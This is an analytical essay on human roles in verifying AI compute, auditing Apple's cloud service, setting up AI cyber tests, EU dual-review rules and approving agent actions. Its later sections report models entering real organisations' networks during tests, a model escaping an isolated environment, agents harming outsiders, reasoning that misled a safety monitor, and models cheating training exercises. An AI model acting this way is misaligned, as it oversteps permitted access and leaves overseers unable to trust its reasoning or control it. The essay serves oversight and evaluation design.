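### What the proposed designs leave to people

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work at the start, when they confirm that a data centre contains the declared hardware and nothing else. Inspectors would return when the operator replaces equipment, when the verifier demands a visit, and at random. Frequent full inspections would be impractical because there are millions of AI chips in the world. The team thinks operators have less to fear from these visits than from many earlier arms inspections, because a person walking through a data centre sees the layout, machines and cables but not the computations.

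Earlier treaties give some support to using inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. In their data on 33 treaties, two-party agreements used the parties' own inspectors, as the ceremony above does, 95% of the time. But the Americans were looking for a banned object, and an AI inspector may have to judge what a general-purpose machine is doing. Few people can do this, and they can earn far more in the AI industry than as inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries at $80,000–130,000 for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers on the most advanced AI. The shortage would matter most in the code review, where errors are hardest to detect later.

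To check the computations themselves, Harack and colleagues rely on both sides verifying the hardware and code. Both sides examine the checking software before it runs and monitor the machines. Hardware in the operator's data centre produces hashes of the data it handles. Later, in a neutral data centre that both sides guard, the operator supplies the data, and the software checks whether the data match the hashes and comply with the rules. People might still judge unclear cases. Since nobody can wipe a person's memory, the team considers barring these assessors from certain jobs for years afterwards or, at the extreme, having them live and work in isolated premises.

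Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, starts from the difficulty of trusting a rival's chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore avoids any chip that both sides must trust, and separates capturing evidence from evaluating it:

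1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off evaluation area inside its own site.
3. Each side's own computers repeat the recorded work there and check it against the rules. A verdict leaves the area only if they agree.

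The parts that both sides must be able to inspect, such as fibre-optic splitters and one-way links, are analogue and contain no logic that could hide a trick.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose attaching a special processor to each AI chip to enforce or report on rules. If two blocs distrust each other, each could make its own version of the processor, and the device would lock when the two disagreed. The part that compares the two versions would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, one from each bloc, but point out that physical defences are harder to verify than code.

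Gloria Z, writing as a MIRI fellow but not on the institute's behalf, is more hopeful about commercial secure chips but says the biggest problem is that they are hard to audit. Open chip designs would let outsiders check more, but they still couldn't see inside the factories. If an auditor inspected the factories, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

| Design | Human steps it removes | Human steps it leaves |
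|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Watching computations; most judging of results | Reviewing code, inspecting hardware, deciding unclear cases |
| Cankaya | Relying on a chip maker's root key; comparing hashes; reading secret data | Installing and guarding the equipment, spot-checking seals and fibre parts, investigating mismatches |
| Aarne and Petrie | Relying on a single maker's processor | Agreeing on a design, overseeing production, checking enclosures |
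| Gloria Z | Checking each attestation by hand | Reviewing and building code, auditing chip makers, accepting their root keys |

Cankaya's design automates the most, but the draft leaves two human parts of the ceremony out of scope: the secure set-up of the system, on which all the later evidence depends, and the investigation that follows a mismatch. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray, so an operator can pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya recognises the problem and asks for an agreed procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Until somebody writes that procedure, the choice between those two findings, which is the decision that matters most to both states, remains out-of-band.

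### Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a ceremony of this kind, though it is between a company and its customers rather than between rival states. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A customer's device sends data only to servers with a valid certificate, so somebody has to decide which servers receive one. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, describes how staff photograph each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, then check the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches.

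EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) combines an auditor's opinion with Apple's description of the procedure. Apple calls it a ceremony, a common industry word for a formal issuing of keys. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part. They first confirm that their toolkit is an approved version. The toolkit then automates most of the work, because one ceremony may cover thousands of servers. Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate. The toolkit also compares the hashes of the server's software with approved values in a public log. Staff can have the toolkit repeat a single check on a single server and show its queries, so that a person can redo the check by hand.

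With the toolkit, people don't have to compare thousands of hashes, but choosing the right version becomes critical because a flaw in it could affect every server in the batch. EY found Apple's controls effective for the year to April 2026. The audit did not cover physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the equipment.

Neither this description nor the one in EY's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025) mentions an outside observer at the ceremony. Apple may still use one, and the auditor is also an outside check. But under the opening notice of the 2026 report, only Apple's management, its business customers and members of its security research device programme may rely on the findings. Ordinary iPhone owners, whose data depend on the ceremony, are not included.

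The larger change since 2024 is that the service no longer runs only on Apple's own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google's data centres, with chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It can add entries, but nobody can alter existing ones unnoticed. The ledger would therefore expose a rewritten list like the one in the seal example, but not an entry that was false when first made. For parts that could leak customers' data, the attestation also depends on at least two root keys from independent suppliers, so one dishonest supplier cannot forge it alone. However, all three chip suppliers are American, and a rival state might not consider them independent of one another.

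### Inspecting code instead of sending inspectors

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can examine its code down to the last byte, prove that it does its job, and design it to keep and transmit nothing else. Human inspectors may notice and remember anything in the room, so nobody can give such guarantees about them.

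Harack's example is a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the AI company Anthropic, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A researcher wrote a test using mock versions of the model and data. People at the institute and Anthropic then separately reviewed the code and the conditions for running it, and signed their approval. The real files were encrypted and sent to a protected chip only after both had signed. The chip ran the test and returned the result to the researcher.

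The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people's work accounted for about 96% of the time. A serious review would probably take much longer, because the "secret" files in the pilot were GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted a simple sign of security like a browser's padlock. The Opera Mini case shows the risk of such a sign, since users may think a padlock guarantees more than it does.

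The method has since worked with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. The organisations still had to approve what would run.

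The obvious reply to Harack is that people choose, build and install the code. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people write the specification. People can also have access to every byte of a program without understanding it. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards as a reason for rival experts to justify each design choice to one another. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

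Harack's argument is strongest on secrecy, where a program that deletes its data is clearly better than a person who has to live in isolation. It is also persuasive for work repeated thousands of times a day. With code, people make their decisions on a few occasions at the start, when both sides can assign more reviewers and take more time. But a mistake on one of those occasions affects every server. A flaw that both sides' reviewers overlook will pass every attestation until somebody reads the code again, whereas an inspector who overlooks a broken seal may notice it on the next visit.

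## Human steps in AI testing, review and approval

A few decisions made when setting up a test for an AI model affect every later run. In legal review and in approving an AI agent's actions, a person has to make a new decision for each case. Applying Ellison's terms to these procedures is again an interpretation.

### Setting up a test

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Testers usually switch off the released model's safeguards to measure everything it can do. The test machines' lack of an internet connection is then the main protection for outsiders.

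In four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the machines did have an internet connection, and its models entered real organisations' systems without permission while trying to complete the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in the first three cases Anthropic wrote the prompt (the model's written instructions), which told the model that it had no internet access. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, provided the environment. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither knew about the open connection until July. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

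| Decision | Who made it | Facts needed | How a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can reach | Anthropic | Whether the machines can reach the internet | The model uses a connection that should not exist |
| Isolate the machines | Irregular | Whether Anthropic expects isolation | An attempt to reach an outside address succeeds |
| Name the fictional target | Irregular | Whether a real organisation uses the name | A search finds one, as it would have in one case |
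| Review the records | Both companies | Which runs had a connection | Outside addresses appear in the network logs |

The person writing the prompt needed to know the actual state of the network, but no step in the procedure supplied it. Similarly, the user in the HTTPS example needed but never received the server's address. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped. Finding the mistake afterwards was much harder. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed nothing, and its first review, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set of runs with internet access. That set included the fourth case, which dated from January and was found only in August.

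The reviewers also had to judge why the models behaved as they did. In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic withdrew that account in September. The reviewers had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Further experiments suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that it was real. In Ellison's terms, the written reasoning was not an authentic channel for judging the models' behavior, because the models under review wrote it.

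In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify the isolation before every test, make sure that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has misconfigured the network, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. Like the e-mail links that Karlof and colleagues tested, the instruction makes an ordinary human mistake less dangerous. Some evidence suggests that clearer limits help. When Anthropic reran parts of one case with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. In another case, the model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

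A check before a test cannot cover everything that happens during it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in a few runs they acted against real people outside their task. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

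In November 2026, AISI tested whether a model could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error had given the model a head start. The error harmed nobody but made the result harder to interpret.

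AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A design review checks the plan, so to find a mistake in the installation, somebody has to compare the running network with the plan, especially the access the model has when it starts.

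This kind of mistake is hard to detect from the score, because success due to extra access looks the same as success due to skill. Repeating the test does not reveal the mistake if every run starts from the same faulty set-up. Comparing models is more informative. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same head start, the head start was not enough on its own to get in. The newer models' success is therefore strong evidence of a large improvement, but weaker evidence of how they would do from the intended starting point.

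People who act on a test result need to know about such errors too. In the abstract of its technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute mentions that the safeguards were off but not that the set-up was faulty. An official who read only the abstract would not know to ask how much the error mattered.

### Review required by law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

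The article adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face seen on a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system.

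Each reviewer has to decide whether the two images show the same person. To do that, they need the original images at a usable quality, some knowledge of how often the system is wrong, and ideally information from outside the system, such as where the person was at the time. If both reviewers wrongly confirm a match, the mistake may go unnoticed until the affected person objects, because the record of two people pressing "confirm" is the same whether or not they compared the faces.

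How much the second reviewer helps again depends on whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of false matches (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, for example a blurred image that makes two strangers look alike. This cause affects 2.5% of false matches, and both reviewers miss all of those. In the other 97.5%, each reviewer still has to miss enough to bring the total to 5%, which is 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 2.56% of them. If these remaining errors are independent, the chance that both reviewers miss a false match is

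0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256² ≈ 0.0256, or about 2.6%.

Out of 10,000 false matches, one reviewer would miss 500. A second reviewer would reduce this to 25 if the errors were independent, but with the common cause about 256 would remain, about ten times as many. A third reviewer subject to the same cause would hardly help, because about 250 would still get through.

Anthropic's test incidents include a real failure of this type. After the incidents, the company tested a monitoring program that examined the models' reasoning for reckless behaviour. The program would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the environment as simulated. The program relied on the same misleading account as the first check, so it was not an independent second check.

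The word "separately" in Article 14 keeps one reviewer from endorsing the other's answer, but it does not require them to look at different evidence. The Act's preamble allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two, and that person has already seen which candidate the system favours. An organisation could do better by hiding the system's confidence score from one reviewer, or by giving that reviewer several faces to choose from without marking the system's choice. It could also mix known false matches into the work and count how often *both* reviewers miss one. With 400 such cases, it should expect about one joint miss if the errors are independent and about ten with the common cause. Each reviewer's own error rate would be 5% either way, so the difference could not be detected from individual error rates.

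### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent edits files, runs commands or sends messages itself to carry out a task. Many products pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, and sorts the ways of keeping an agent within the user's wishes into five types.

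| Mechanism | What the user does | Products using it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which folders, services or networks the agent may use | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Accepts or rejects single actions as they come up | 15 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Marks which sources of data are trustworthy | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing; an AI model compares each action with the user's request | 0 |

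Wang and colleagues found no mechanism that combines low effort with strong security. They rate runtime approval as strong but tiring, since one programming task can produce dozens of requests. Users can click "always allow", but that widens the agent's permissions for later actions, and only two of the 21 products let users narrow them again. The ratings are the team's own judgement, based on public documents and earlier research rather than a user study. The rating for runtime approval is also generous, because approval gives strong security only if the person reads each request, and the team itself warns that tired users turn into "OK-button machines".

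Wang and colleagues rely on weak evidence when they infer from the popularity of these mechanisms that human participation works better than automation. An approval request is easy to build and shifts some of the responsibility for a bad outcome to the user, so it could be popular even if it didn't work better. A stronger argument is that only the user knows some of the facts. For example, no AI model can work out from "tidy up this project" that one untidy folder holds the only copy of a client's photographs.

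The user, in turn, depends on what the request shows. Suppose an agent asks to run a program called "cleanup". The user needs to know which files it will delete, whether a backup exists, and whether the idea came from the user's task or from a web page the agent read. If the screen shows only the program's name, the user can see that the step is plausible but can't judge whether to approve it. A longer explanation from the agent would not be enough, because the agent would be describing its own action. It would be better for a separate program to work out the list of files from the action itself and display it. A user who wrongly approves the request may not notice the mistake until they look for the deleted files.

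Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) extend the kind of proof in Basin's 2015 work on trusted devices. In *I-HITL*, they show that approval is reliable evidence of a person's consent only if it passes through a trusted device, or an equivalent, that the agent doesn't control.

People's approval habits change as they gain experience. Anthropic published figures on this in February 2026, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, for its programming agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and among highly experienced users the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

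Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Both figures fit this explanation, which counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But the figures don't measure whether the interruptions prevented harm. A user may interrupt because the code is clumsy and still overlook a dangerous command. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it early, so the experienced group could have been more trusting from the start.

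### More decisions or fewer?

A common objection to adding human steps is that people who have to consent all day begin to do so by habit. A program can instead handle routine actions and ask a person only about the few that matter, with better information. Wang and colleagues favour this approach and cite RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action seems risky. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, though none of the 21 products had adopted it.

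Whether fewer decisions are safer depends on what the program lets through. Let *M* be the share of dangerous actions that a person approves when asked about everything, *m* the share when asked only about a few, and *f* the share that the program lets through without asking. Fewer decisions are safer if

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m* < *M*.

If a tired user approves half of all dangerous actions, a well-informed one approves 20%, and the program lets through 10%, the total falls from 50% to 28%. But if the user approved only 20% to begin with, and the better display reduces this to 15%, the total rises to 23.5%. These numbers are invented. A company that wants to remove approval requests would have to measure all three rates for its own product, and *M* is the hardest to measure because dangerous requests are rare.

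The test incidents give some evidence on *f*. Anthropic estimated that the program that screens actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main cases. Three cases are far too few to give a rate, and the one the program would have missed was a serious attack on a real system.

A person who sees only the difficult cases can fall into a habit too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag faulty training exercises, including ones a model can pass by cheating, and people decide what to do about each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so the faulty exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was producing exercises faster than it could check them. It is now tightening the conditions under which a reviewer may dismiss a flag, which makes each decision slower.

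The case for fewer human decisions is strongest for agents that ask for approval dozens of times during one task, because most of those requests concern harmless actions and users get into the habit of clicking to approve. It does not apply to setting up a test. Trying to reach the internet before the first run could have exposed the open connection, and a tester would have to take this extra step only once per test.
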